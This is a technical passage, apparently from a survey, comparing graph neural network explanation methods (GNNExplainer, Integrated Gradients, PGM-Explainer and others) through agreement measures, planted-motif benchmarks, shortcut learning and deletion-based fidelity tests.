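Requiring a connected subgraph can also distort the explanation. If a molecule has two NO₂ groups at opposite ends and the model uses both, SubgraphX has to leave one out or include all the atoms between them. It outputs a set of nodes without ranking the edges among them, so a comparison with edge scores has to treat those edges as equal. SubgraphX also needs a lot of computation, because at every step of every round it computes a Shapley value for each possible pruning, and each value takes many runs of the model.

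### Surrogates and counterfactuals

The two remaining approaches are further from scoring edges directly. PGM-Explainer (Vu and Thai, 2020) changes node features and leaves the edges unchanged. In each of many rounds, it picks nodes at random, replaces their features with the average over all nodes, and records which nodes it changed and whether the prediction changed significantly. It then uses statistical tests to remove the nodes that seem unrelated to the prediction, and fits a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, to the rest. This simpler model, or surrogate, is the explanation.

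A Bayesian network can show how a node's probable role depends on what is known about other nodes, which a list of scores can't. In one of Vu and Thai's examples, the surrogate gives a node a 47.2% probability of having its predicted role when nothing is known about its surroundings, and 65.8% once the state of one neighbour is known. The method also works on any model that can be queried, including models that don't accept fractional edges. Vu and Thai criticised GNNExplainer for requiring a model that accepts them.

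But anyone who wants edge scores has to construct them from the node scores, for example by averaging the scores of the two end nodes. The choice of replacement matters here too. Suppose that an average neighbour would send the four-neighbour node 0.5. Replacing the features of each neighbour in turn then changes the logit by −2.5, −0.5, +2.5 and +0.5. The neighbour that sent 0 now has an effect, because 0 is less than average, and the −2 neighbour has as large an effect as the +3 neighbour. The method records only whether a change was significant, so it also discards the signs.

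Counterfactual explainers look for the smallest change that would have led to a different prediction. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *DEGREE*, describe CF-GNNExplainer, a method from 2021, as a search for the fewest edges whose removal changes the prediction. In symbols, it looks for

$$\min_{R}\,|R| \quad\text{such that the predicted class of } G\setminus R \text{ is not } c$$

For the four-neighbour node, the answer is the +3 edge alone, since deleting it lowers the logit from 2 to −1 and changes the class. Deleting the +1 edge only lowers the logit to 1, so the class stays the same.

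This kind of explanation is easy to state, and easy to check by deleting the edges and seeing whether the class changes. Finding one is harder, because a graph with 50 edges has 19,600 sets of three. Several sets can also tie for the smallest, and the definition doesn't specify which to choose. The −2 edge can't appear in the answer for this node, since deleting it only makes the model more certain of its prediction. The +1 edge supports the prediction, but it doesn't appear either, because deleting other edges is enough to change the class.

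## How far the methods disagree when compared directly

On the four-neighbour node, occlusion and the gradient method disagreed about the second most important edge. Measuring how far explainers disagree on trained models requires a similarity score for pairs of explanations. Researchers use several such scores, and these can differ widely for the same pair.

### Four measures of agreement

The simplest approach is to take the top $k$ edges from each explainer and count how many they share. The Jaccard index divides the number of edges in both lists by the number in at least one:

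$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose a graph has 20 edges, and two explainers' top-five lists share two of them. Together the lists contain eight different edges, so the Jaccard index is 2/8 = 0.25. Dividing by the length of one list instead gives 2/5 = 0.4. Two explainers that each picked five edges at random would share $5\times5/20 = 1.25$ edges on average, and would share two or more about 37% of the time. An overlap of two is therefore weak evidence that the explainers found the same thing. An overlap of four would be strong evidence, since only about 0.5% of random pairs share four or more.

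Rank correlation compares the whole rankings. Spearman's coefficient is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of edge $i$, and $n$ is the number of edges. It is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The drawback is that the order of the unimportant edges counts as much as the order of the important ones. In the 20-edge graph, suppose the second explainer swaps the first one's top five edges with the next five and leaves the rest in place. The top-five lists then have nothing in common, but $\rho$ is 0.81. If the explainers instead agree exactly on the top five and order the other 15 at random, $\rho$ averages only 0.58.

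Sign agreement is the share of the top $k$ edges that appear in both lists with the same sign. It doesn't work for masks, which have no negative values.

Cosine similarity treats each explanation as a list of numbers and measures the angle between the two lists:

$$\cos(m,m') = \frac{\sum_i m_i m'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i m_i'^2}}$$

Cosine similarity needs no cut-off and ignores overall scale, which helps when one explainer's scores are all much smaller than another's. He and Mishne used it to compare GNNExplainer's masks with gradients. But it can be high for masks that have little in common. If one mask gives half the edges a weight of 0.57 and the rest 0.43, and a second mask swaps the two weights, their cosine similarity is 0.96. GNNExplainer can return masks about this flat if its training is short.

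The four-neighbour node shows how much these choices matter. When we explained the probability, the gradients were 0.31, 0.10, −0.21 and 0, and the occlusion scores were 0.61, 0.15, −0.10 and 0.

| Measure | Edges ranked by size of score | Edges ranked by signed score |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index of the top two | 0.33 | 1 |
| Sign agreement in the top two | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rank correlation | 0.8 | 1 |
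| Cosine similarity (uses no ranking) | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The two methods disagree about the second edge if strong evidence against the class counts as important, but they rank the edges identically if only support for the class counts.

### The disagreement problem outside graphs

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. An earlier paper had found low rank correlations between explanation methods, but Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most took disagreement to mean different top features, a different order among them, or different signs. All but one thought the raw values weren't comparable between methods.

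Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four compare the top $k$ features of two explanations by whether both include a feature, give it the same rank, give it the same sign, or match on both rank and sign. The other two are Spearman's rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

They applied the measures to two tables of personal data, a collection of news texts and a set of images. None of the data were graphs. The six methods were the plain gradient, three variants of it including Integrated Gradients, and two that perturb the input, LIME and KernelSHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model around one input, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values.

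On COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. The methods appeared to agree more when compared by the overlap between their top-five lists, partly because two lists of five out of seven features must share at least three, and random lists share 71% of their features on average. For the news texts, which typically had about 44 words, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

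Some pairs of methods disagreed much more than others. On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients agreed closely with the gradient multiplied by the input. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Krishna and colleagues suggest this is because the first two scored large patches and the other two scored single pixels. That is plausible, but the pairs differ in method as well as in the units they scored, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

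In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and said which they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and the gradient multiplied by the input 7.0% of the time. Their reasons were mostly a method's theory or publication date, a match with their intuition, or a belief that LIME and KernelSHAP suit tabular data. Of the fourteen participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five had no way to resolve them, and two used measures such as fidelity. The sample is very small, but it suggests that few people had a tested procedure.

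### A student study of six GNN explainers

Goel, Maladkar and colleagues extended the question to graphs in *Disagreement in Graph Neural Network Explanation Methods*, a small student project for a course at the University of Texas at Austin. They trained GNNs to classify papers in two citation networks, Cora and CiteSeer, and to classify whole graphs in MUTAG and PROTEINS, where the label is whether a protein is an enzyme. They compared Integrated Gradients, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, PGM-Explainer, CAM and Grad-CAM. The last two score nodes by weighting their final states, CAM with the classifier's weights and Grad-CAM with gradients.

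To make the outputs comparable, Goel and colleagues converted each one to a list of important nodes. They kept nodes with scores above 0.5, and where an explainer scored edges, they took the nodes at the ends of its important edges. They measured the overlap between lists with the Jaccard index, averaged over all correctly classified nodes or graphs. The overlaps were low on all four datasets, but they report them only as heatmaps and don't compare them with the overlap expected by chance.

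For the GCN on the citation networks, PGExplainer, CAM and Grad-CAM agreed with one another, but only because each returned every neighbour that the model's layers could reach. This also makes the rest of the comparison harder to interpret. If one explainer returns all 30 reachable nodes and another returns three of them, the Jaccard index is 0.1, although the second list lies entirely inside the first. Because three of the six explainers returned everything, only 3 of the 15 pairs compare two explainers that both selected a subset of the reachable nodes.

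Goel and colleagues also checked whether the explainers chose similar kinds of nodes. They averaged the centrality of each explainer's nodes, a measure of how well connected a node is, and compared these averages across graphs. In PROTEINS the averages were close, so they concluded that the explainers gave alternative explanations with similar connectivity. This conclusion is doubtful because one of their measures, degree centrality, depends on the size of the graph. It divides a node's number of edges by the largest number it could have, so a node with three edges scores 0.33 in a graph of 10 nodes and 0.03 in a graph of 100. Any two explainers will therefore get high averages on small proteins and low averages on large ones, whichever nodes they pick.

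The study is good evidence that popular explainers, run with standard software, can return very different nodes, but it doesn't give a reliable figure for how much they differ on edges.

### Few larger comparisons measure agreement

Most comparisons of GNN explainers measure how good each one is and don't report whether they choose the same edges. Amara and colleagues' table of earlier papers shows whether each one measured accuracy, Fid+, Fid− and running time, but has no column for agreement. In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), Longa, Azzolin and colleagues tested twelve explainers on eight types of GNN, but scored them on plausibility and fidelity. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026), a study of biological networks, compares explainers by whether they find planted signals.

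Two methods can get the same quality scores while selecting different edges, so these scores don't measure agreement. In the node-classification results of *Measuring What Matters*, the gradient-based methods Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation both score 0.84 for edge pertinence and 39.6 for edge compactness, but the table doesn't show whether they selected the same edges.

"Consistency" in a paper's title usually means agreement between runs of a single explainer rather than between explainers. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), for example, counts how many top edges change between runs. He and Mishne's cosine similarities are the main exception because they compare different explainers, but they cover only a few.

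*On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions* (Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues, 2024) shows that different methods mark different edges on BA-2Motifs, at every threshold from the top 10% of edges to the top 90%. In *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs* (2024), two methods also disagree about a model that scores how similar two entities are. Integrated Gradients gave the most credit to the entities' links to "Plant" and "Flowering Plant". GNNExplainer found a few edges that raised the similarity score, but none of them touched either entity.

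### How thresholds and conversions change the result

Overlap depends heavily on the share of edges that each explainer keeps. If two explainers each keep a share $p$ of a large graph's edges at random, their Jaccard index will be about $p/(2-p)$.

| Share of edges kept | Jaccard index by chance | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
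| 90% | 0.82 | 0.80 |

An index of 0.5 therefore indicates strong agreement at 10% but is impossible at 90%. Papers also define sparsity in opposite ways. A sparsity of 10% means keeping 10% of the edges in the paper by Rezaei and colleagues, but removing 10% in the survey by Yuan and colleagues.

A fixed threshold can make two explainers appear to disagree when they rank the edges identically. Suppose one explainer scores four edges 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and another gives exactly half of each score. The rankings are identical and the cosine similarity is 1. But at a threshold of 0.5, the first explainer keeps three edges and the second keeps none, so the Jaccard index is 0. Longa and colleagues avoided this by rescaling every mask to run from 0 to 1. However, they discarded only masks with a range below 0.001, so a mask whose weights all lie between 0.500 and 0.502 would be kept and, after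 rescaling, would look as decisive as any other.

Thresholds also affect quality scores. One test in *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), a benchmark of molecules, depends on which importance values count as outliers. The cut-off is a multiple of the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values. Deconvolution outscored GraphMask by 0.52 to 0.27 with a multiple of 1, but GraphMask led by 0.99 to 0.96 with a multiple of 3.

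Comparing explanations by the nodes their edges touch, instead of by the edges themselves, can hide disagreement. In a square A–B–C–D, suppose one explainer picks the edges AB and CD, and another picks BC and DA. They share no edges, but both sets of edges touch all four corners, so the Jaccard index is 0 for edges and 1 for nodes. The effect is less dramatic in larger graphs. If every node has three edges and two explainers each keep half the edges at random, the index is about 0.33 for edges. It is about 0.78 for nodes, because a node drops out only if all three of its edges do.

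The rule for converting edge weights to node weights also matters. Suppose an explainer gives one of a node's five edges a weight of 1 and the others 0. Under the rule that Goel and colleagues used, the node is important because one of its edges is. Longa and colleagues gave each node the average weight of its edges, which is 0.2 here and would fall below a threshold of 0.5.

Converting node explanations to edge explanations loses information in a different way. Rezaei and colleagues scored each edge by averaging the Grad-CAM scores of its two end nodes. If all five nodes of a house score the same, so do all six of its edges, and the method can't single out the edge that distinguishes a house from a cycle. The node sets that SubgraphX returns have the same problem.

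The same edge scores can produce different subgraphs, depending on how the edges are selected. Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, applied five explainers to a GNN that detects malicious programs. They built subgraphs from the same scores using two rules. The first took the highest-scoring edges anywhere in the graph. The second started from the top edge and repeatedly added the highest-scoring edge that touched the subgraph so far. They measured how often the model classified a program correctly from the subgraph alone. For GNNExplainer, the second rule nearly doubled this accuracy at most subgraph sizes. The explainers ranked in the same order by accuracy under both rules, with the gradient-based methods first and GNNExplainer last.

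## The view that a good method recovers a known answer

Nobody can collect the true explanation from a trained GNN. *Zorro* (2021), which introduces another explainer, calls this a dilemma with no clear solution. Many researchers therefore compare explainers on tasks designed to have a known answer. They plant a motif that determines the label, train a model until it makes almost no mistakes, and prefer the explainer that finds the motif. *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual steps as choosing a dataset with annotated explanations, training a GNN to high test accuracy, running the explainer, and measuring how well its scores match the annotations.

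This approach suits graphs unusually well because one can compute the right attribution from the rule that produced the label. In images and text, the right attribution ultimately depends on subjective human judgment, as Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*. Comparing an explainer's output with the known answer takes little compute, is repeatable, and doesn't require running the model on altered graphs. The comparison can also rule out explainers. If a model reliably separates graphs that differ only in a motif, it must be using something in that motif, so an explainer that ranks all of the motif's edges near the bottom has missed what the model uses.

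### Planted motifs and how to score them

The 2019 GNNExplainer paper introduced several of the standard benchmarks. BA-Shapes starts from a Barabási–Albert (BA) graph, which is grown by adding nodes that tend to connect to already well-connected ones. Five-node house shapes are then attached at random places. The model has to predict each node's role in a house, or that it belongs to none, and the correct explanation for a house node is its house. BA-Community joins two such graphs and has eight labels instead of four. Tree-Cycles attaches cycles to a tree, and Tree-Grid attaches three-by-three grids. BA-2Motifs applies the same idea to classifying whole graphs, using houses and cycles.

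Most papers measure the match with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen item from the answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen item outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. An alternative is the Jaccard index between the answer and an equal number of the explainer's top-scoring items.

Suppose a graph has 25 nodes, five of them in the motif, and an explainer ranks two wrong nodes first and then all five motif nodes. Each motif node beats 18 of the 20 others, so the AUROC is 0.90. But only three of the top five nodes are right, so the Jaccard index is 3/7, or 0.43. (Guessing gives about 0.12.)

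Explainers can rank differently on the two scores. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, tested a GIN on BA-2Motifs and found an AUROC of 0.89 for Integrated Gradients and 0.82 for GNNExplainer. GNNExplainer had a slightly higher Jaccard index, 0.57 to 0.54, but the standard deviations were above 0.1, so the two were effectively tied on that score.

### Molecules with computable answers

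In 2020, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues applied the approach to molecules. They labeled each molecule by a rule, such as "contains a benzene ring" or "contains both a fluoride and a carbonyl group", and took the atoms that satisfy the rule as the answer. For rules with two groups, the data contain equal numbers of molecules with both groups, only the first, only the second, and neither, so a model that detects only one group can't reach high accuracy. If a molecule has two copies of a group, an explanation that marks either copy or both counts as correct.

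They trained many versions of each network and kept the best 10%, all with predictive performance above 95%. CAM and Integrated Gradients matched the answers best, and attention weights did poorly. As a check, they ran the explainers on untrained networks, where the scores fell to chance.

These results provide little evidence about edges, because the known answers were sets of atoms and each bond's score was split equally between its two atoms. Integrated Gradients also had an advantage it wouldn't have with an ordinary model. The training data included "null graphs" with every atom and bond type blanked out, split evenly between the two labels, so that the model's prediction for the baseline would be neutral.

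Another of their experiments is more convincing, because the correct explanation changes with what the model has learned. The labels depended only on whether a molecule contained a group P, but a growing share of the training molecules with P also contained a second group, Q. As that share grew, the models became worse at detecting P alone and better at detecting P and Q together. A faithful explainer should therefore start to highlight Q too, even though Q doesn't affect the labels. CAM and Integrated Gradients did this most consistently.

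Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues also noticed that attributions became less accurate late in training, even without overfitting. Scoring attributions against the answer key can't show whether the explanation methods became less faithful to the models or the models began solving the task differently while predicting just as well.

### When the model takes another route

In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) made this their central objection to scoring explanations against a known answer. High accuracy shows that a model's labels are right, but doesn't show which edges it used. If the model solved the task another way, a faithful explainer will pick out the edges the model used and get a low score, while an explainer that always highlights houses will get a high one.

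One cause is redundant evidence. A house consists of a square with a triangle on top. In BA-2Motifs, the graphs with a five-node cycle contain neither of these smaller shapes, so a model could recognize a house by either one alone. If a model uses only the triangle, an explainer that returns exactly those three edges gets a Jaccard index of 0.5, because the house has six edges. An explainer that returns the whole house gets 1, although the model didn't use half of those edges.

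Another cause is a default class. A model for BA-2Motifs could detect only the extra edge that distinguishes a house and output "cycle" whenever that edge is absent. For a graph with a cycle, no edge supports the prediction, so the faithful explanation is empty, even though the answer key lists the cycle's five edges.

A weakly trained model causes a similar problem. If it gets only 85% of the labels right, it hasn't fully learned the rule, and even its correct predictions may depend on something else. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the same warning and adds that trivial baselines, such as choosing a random node or edge, can recover the known answer in some benchmarks.

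A crude method might do well on BA-Shapes because the answer for a house node is the house around it, which includes many of the nearest edges. Amara and colleagues found that personalized PageRank, which ranks parts of a graph by how often a random walk from the chosen node visits them, did best on the synthetic benchmarks. PageRank doesn't use the model, so its scores would be the same for a perfect GNN and an untrained one and can't explain either.

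Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found clear cases of models classifying graphs without relying on the intended motif in three common benchmarks. In BA-2Motifs, each graph has 25 nodes, with 25 edges if it contains a cycle and 26 if it contains a house. Counting each edge at both ends, that is an average of 2.00 or 2.08 edges per node, so a model can classify every graph correctly by counting edges. The average also separates the classes in BA2grid, where the model is meant to detect a grid, and in GridHouse, where it is meant to detect a grid and a house together.

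Fontanesi and colleagues trained a GIN, a GraphConv network and a graph echo state network (GESN), all of which reached 100% accuracy. GraphConv has separate weights for a node and its neighbours. The GESN applies one layer repeatedly with fixed, untrained weights. The researchers scored the explanations against the planted motif and against a second answer key, the nodes with more than three edges, which raise the average. The table gives CAM's AUROC for the planted motif first and the well-connected nodes second.

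| Benchmark | GESN | GIN | GraphConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | 0.81 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 0.73 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.77 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.84 / 0.97 |
| GridHouse | 0.70 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.95 / 0.90 |

Judged only against the planted key, CAM would seem to work worse on the GESN, but it matches the second key perfectly on that model. The GIN fits the planted key better on every benchmark. GraphConv fits it better on two benchmarks but not on BA-2Motifs, which doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that the GIN and GraphConv tend to use the planted rule.

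The second key isn't certain either. A model that only counts edges depends on all of them equally, so no ranking of edges would be right. Integrated Gradients also matched the well-connected nodes almost perfectly for all three networks on BA2grid and GridHouse. Fontanesi and colleagues attribute this to how the method behaves when node features carry no information. Still, the edge counts show that these benchmarks have more than one solution.

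### Tasks that leave only one route

Faber and colleagues still relied on known answers, but they proposed tasks in which a model can be right only by using the intended edges. In their infection task, some nodes of a random directed graph are infected, and the model predicts how many steps each node is from the nearest infected one. The test covers only nodes with a single shortest path from an infected node. If that path has three steps, no other path can bring information about an infected node within three layers, so a model that correctly predicts "three" must have used this one.

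The path explains why the distance is at most three, but the distance is exactly three only because no infected node is closer. It is debatable whether the edges from healthy neighbours belong in the explanation, and the answer key leaves them out.

The negative-evidence task tests whether an explainer can recognize edges that count against a prediction. A node's label depends on which of two colours is more common among its neighbours, and uncoloured neighbours don't count. If blue is more common, the edges to blue neighbours support the prediction, those to red neighbours oppose it, and the rest are irrelevant. He and Mishne recount that GNNExplainer failed to distinguish negative from irrelevant evidence on this task, just as it gave the −2 edge and the 0 edge of the four-neighbour node the same weight of zero. The code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* uses a one-layer model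 for this task, so each edge has only one role to explain.

These tasks answer the objection about other routes much better than houses do. The price is that few real problems look like them.

*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduced ShapeGGen, a generator in the GraphXAI benchmark library that can vary the size and other properties of its graphs. In the version that Sloneker, Patel and colleagues (2024) used in *BetaExplainer*, every node has either one or two houses in its immediate neighbourhood, and the number of houses determines its label. The 2022 paper reports that eight explainers did badly on graphs with large answers.

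ShapeGGen is designed to avoid redundant and trivial answers, but a model may still be able to predict its labels without relying on the houses as much as the answer key assumes. In the baseline data, 4 of the 11 node features correlate with the label. Neighbours also tend to share a label, so a model could use their features too.

### How much depends on the network

If different networks solve the same task in different ways, a test on one network may not apply to another. Most comparisons before 2022 used only one type of network, usually a GCN. Longa and colleagues compared eight types, including a GCN, a GAT, a GIN and one that merges nodes into clusters, on six datasets for node and graph classification. He and Mishne cite this study as finding that GINs are substantially harder to explain.

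The reason may be that a GIN's plain sums preserve counts, such as how many neighbours a node has, which would give it more ways to solve a task without the whole motif. This is only a conjecture. The size of the small network inside each GIN layer is probably not the reason, since Longa and colleagues limited it to a single layer.

Other results suggest that GINs aren't always hard to explain. In the table above, CAM matched the planted motif better on the GIN than on the GESN every time, and Integrated Gradients matched it perfectly on the GIN for BA-2Motifs. In *B-XAIC Dataset*, more accurate networks tended to have better node explanations on the structural tasks, with a correlation of 0.93 for counting rings. The GIN was the most accurate network there. A network's type seems to matter mainly because it affects what the network learns on a given task.

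Longa and colleagues scored both plausibility and fidelity. If an explanation doesn't match the motif but the prediction depends strongly on its edges, the model probably used other evidence and the explainer may be right. If the explanation matches the motif but the prediction barely depends on those edges, it is plausible but unfaithful. When both scores are poor, the explainer is the most likely cause, although redundant evidence can also lower a fidelity score.

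On BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of molecules, *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* found that explainers' scores against the answer key correlated strongly with their scores for necessity and sufficiency. This is some evidence in favour of answer keys, since we would expect this correlation if the models used the planted motifs. But *BAGEL* notes that it isn't always clear whether a model used the planted answer. A correlation across explainers can't show whether it did for a particular prediction.

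### Newer benchmarks from real molecules

The best recent attempt to combine real data with known answers is probably *B-XAIC Dataset*, from 2025. It gives the answers for both atoms and bonds in 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds. Its seven tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus, any halogen, an indole (a benzene ring fused to a five-atom ring with one nitrogen), any of 480 patterns that interfere with laboratory tests, more than four rings, and a ring with more than six atoms.

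In the benchmark's default class, molecules don't contain the pattern, so the correct explanation is that no atom or bond stands out. An explainer passes if none of its scores is an outlier. For molecules that contain the pattern, the benchmark uses AUROC. The scores below are for bonds in a GIN, averaged over the tasks that involve bonds.

| Explainer | AUROC with the pattern present | Pass rate with no pattern |
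|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Deconvolution | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| GNNExplainer | about 0.60 | 0.56 |
| GraphMask | 0.54 | 0.35 |

PGExplainer ranked bonds best when there was something to find, but it also singled out some bonds in 98% of the cases where there was nothing to find. An explainer that gave every bond the same score would have a perfect pass rate but an AUROC of 0.5, so both columns are needed to judge a method. Even the best AUROC is low for a network that classifies most of these molecules correctly.

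*B-XAIC Dataset* checks whether the network used the intended patterns by replacing the atoms in the answer with carbon. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 99.8% to 0 for boron and from 99.3% to 8.6% for indoles. For the interference patterns, it fell only from 94.0% to 39.6%, so the network must have had other clues there. The network also recognized indoles almost perfectly in randomly assembled, chemically impossible molecules, which suggests that it didn't depend on their usual surroundings.

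For boron, this is close to proof. The indole result is weaker than it looks, because eight of an indole's nine ring atoms are already carbon, so the replacement changes only the nitrogen. It shows that the network depends on the nitrogen, but it doesn't show that the network depends on every bond in the two rings. An explainer that gives high scores to the bonds near the nitrogen and low scores to the far side of the benzene ring would be marked down, even though it might be describing the network correctly.

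A similar doubt applies to the molecules that Groß and colleagues built by attaching a benzene ring with two halogen atoms to real molecular scaffolds. The nine classes combine three halogens with three relative positions on the ring, so a model needs both the atom types and the structure. The official answer is all six ring carbons and both halogens. But when the halogens sit on adjacent carbons, those two carbons and the halogens could be enough to determine the class, and the other four carbons would be unnecessary.

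The 2025 paper by Fontanesi and colleagues instead extracts answers from existing datasets. It uses Weisfeiler–Leman colouring, a procedure that repeatedly labels each node by the labels of its neighbours and can distinguish everything that an ordinary message-passing GNN can. The method looks for a pattern that separates the classes within some subset of the molecules, keeps that subset, and uses the pattern as the answer. This produced 15 datasets with realistic structures and could produce more than 2,000. The method guarantees that a GNN can learn the pattern but not that a particular GNN did, so the paper calls its answers proxies.

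### What a good or bad score supports

A bad score is strong evidence against an explainer when there is independent evidence that the model uses the known answer. In the boron task, the network detects no boron compounds once the boron is removed, so an explainer that ranks the boron atom below most of the others has missed something the prediction depends on. On BA-2Motifs, a bad score could just as easily mean that the model counts edges.

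Good scores are harder to interpret. PageRank achieved them without access to a model, and a method that scores well on one benchmark often doesn't score well on the next. GNNExplainer and Integrated Gradients had similar Jaccard indices on BA-2Motifs, but on the molecules with two halogens, Groß and colleagues measured 0.36 for GNNExplainer and 0.83 for Integrated Gradients. Both benchmarks have verified answers and nearly perfect models, yet the BA-2Motifs results alone would have given no reason to choose one method over the other.

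Results on synthetic benchmarks carry over even less reliably to real data. Amara and colleagues found that most papers introducing an explainer rank the methods differently on synthetic and real datasets, and He and Mishne describe some methods as brittle on real data despite strong results on synthetic benchmarks. In a real toxicity dataset, the label may depend on many interacting features, and the model may have learned some of them along with a few shortcuts. A house benchmark doesn't test whether an explainer can separate those features from the shortcuts.

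## The view that a good method predicts how the model reacts when edges are removed

Deletion tests such as Fid+ and Fid− measure how the model's output changes when edges are removed, so we can use them to check an explanation of a toxicity prediction without knowing which bonds actually cause toxicity. If the model relied on the bonds that the explainer ranked highest, removing them should change the output a lot, and removing the lowest-ranked bonds should change it much less.

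Deletion tests work on almost any dataset. If the model has learned a shortcut, an explainer that marks the shortcut will do badly against a chemist's annotations but well in a deletion test. The tests also apply to wrong predictions, so the model doesn't have to be accurate.

Deleting edges also answers a question people often have. An investigator who asks whether a payment led a model to flag an account may want to know whether the model would still have flagged the account without the payment.

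### Early benchmarks and random edges

Amara and colleagues built their 2022 benchmark, GraphFramEx, around Fid+ and Fid−, and combined the two in a characterization score. With equal weights, it is

$$\text{char} = \frac{2\,\text{Fid}^+\,(1-\text{Fid}^-)}{\text{Fid}^+ + (1-\text{Fid}^-)}$$

This is a harmonic mean, so a bad result on either part pulls the score down. The four bonds in the earlier example, with a Fid+ of 0.60 and a Fid− of 0.05, score 0.74. The explanation for the molecule with two copies of a harmful group, with a Fid+ of 0.03 and a Fid− of 0.02, scores 0.06, although the group it identified was enough for the prediction.

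The best method depended on the data, even with a single scoring rule. Saliency, which scores an edge by the size of its gradient, did best on ten real datasets. PageRank did best on the synthetic datasets, and GNNExplainer did best on data from eBay.

In *GNNX-BENCH*, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2024) studied explainers that perturb the graph. They argued that papers introducing new explainers did not test them in diverse enough ways, and examined how stable the explainers are under noise, different GNN architectures and randomness in the explainers' own training. This randomness affects deletion tests because two runs of GNNExplainer can rank the edges differently, so a score from one run may be partly due to chance.

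A fidelity score also needs a baseline, because deleting any four bonds from a molecule is likely to change the output somewhat. If four random bonds give a Fid+ of 0.25, an explainer that gets 0.30 has found little. Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2022 that random edges sometimes matched leading explainers. Such a result can mean that the explainers are bad, or that no edge matters much to the prediction. For example, if a paper's words already determine its predicted topic, no ranking of its citations can beat a random one by much.

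### Deletion curves in a 2026 benchmark

*Measuring What Matters*, published in July 2026, makes the random baseline part of the score. For each prediction, it ranks the edges in the computation graph by their attributions and removes them one at a time, highest first. It records the model's output after each removal and stops when the predicted class changes or 100 edges are gone. The number of removals is the edge compactness, for which lower is better. It then removes edges in a random order and counts the steps at which the explainer's order had lowered the output further. Averaged over $N$ random orders, this share is the edge pertinence:

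$$\text{pertinence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[C(k) < C_j(k)\big]$$

Here $K$ is the edge compactness, $C(k)$ is the output after $k$ removals in the explainer's order, and $C_j(k)$ is the output after $k$ removals in the $j$-th random order. The benchmark uses 30 to 100 random orders, stopping before 100 if the average settles.

The study covered ten tasks, one node-level and one edge-level for each of five datasets. The classification tasks used Cora, a GitHub network and BA-Shapes. For each task, the study used eight explainers to explain 100 predictions from two-layer GCNs and GATs, producing about two million explanations, including repeats. The table gives averages for the classification tasks.

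| Explainer | Edge pertinence, node classification | Edge pertinence, edge classification | Edge compactness, node classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 0.84 | 37.0 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 0.83 | 38.4 |
| Deconvolution | 0.84 | 0.81 | 39.6 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.84 | 0.81 | 39.6 |
| LRP | 0.75 | 0.58 | 43.1 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.63 | 42.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.54 | 42.8 |
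| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.31 | 61.4 |

For edges, Input×Gradient is the edge gradient, because every edge starts with a weight of 1. It took about 0.01 seconds per explanation and did as well as Integrated Gradients within the margin of error, so the paper recommends it as the default. Saliency came sixth out of eight here, although it did best on real data in GraphFramEx. It usually drops the gradient's sign, which probably explains its lower score. On the four-neighbour node, it would rank the −2 edge second, even though deleting that edge makes the model more confident.

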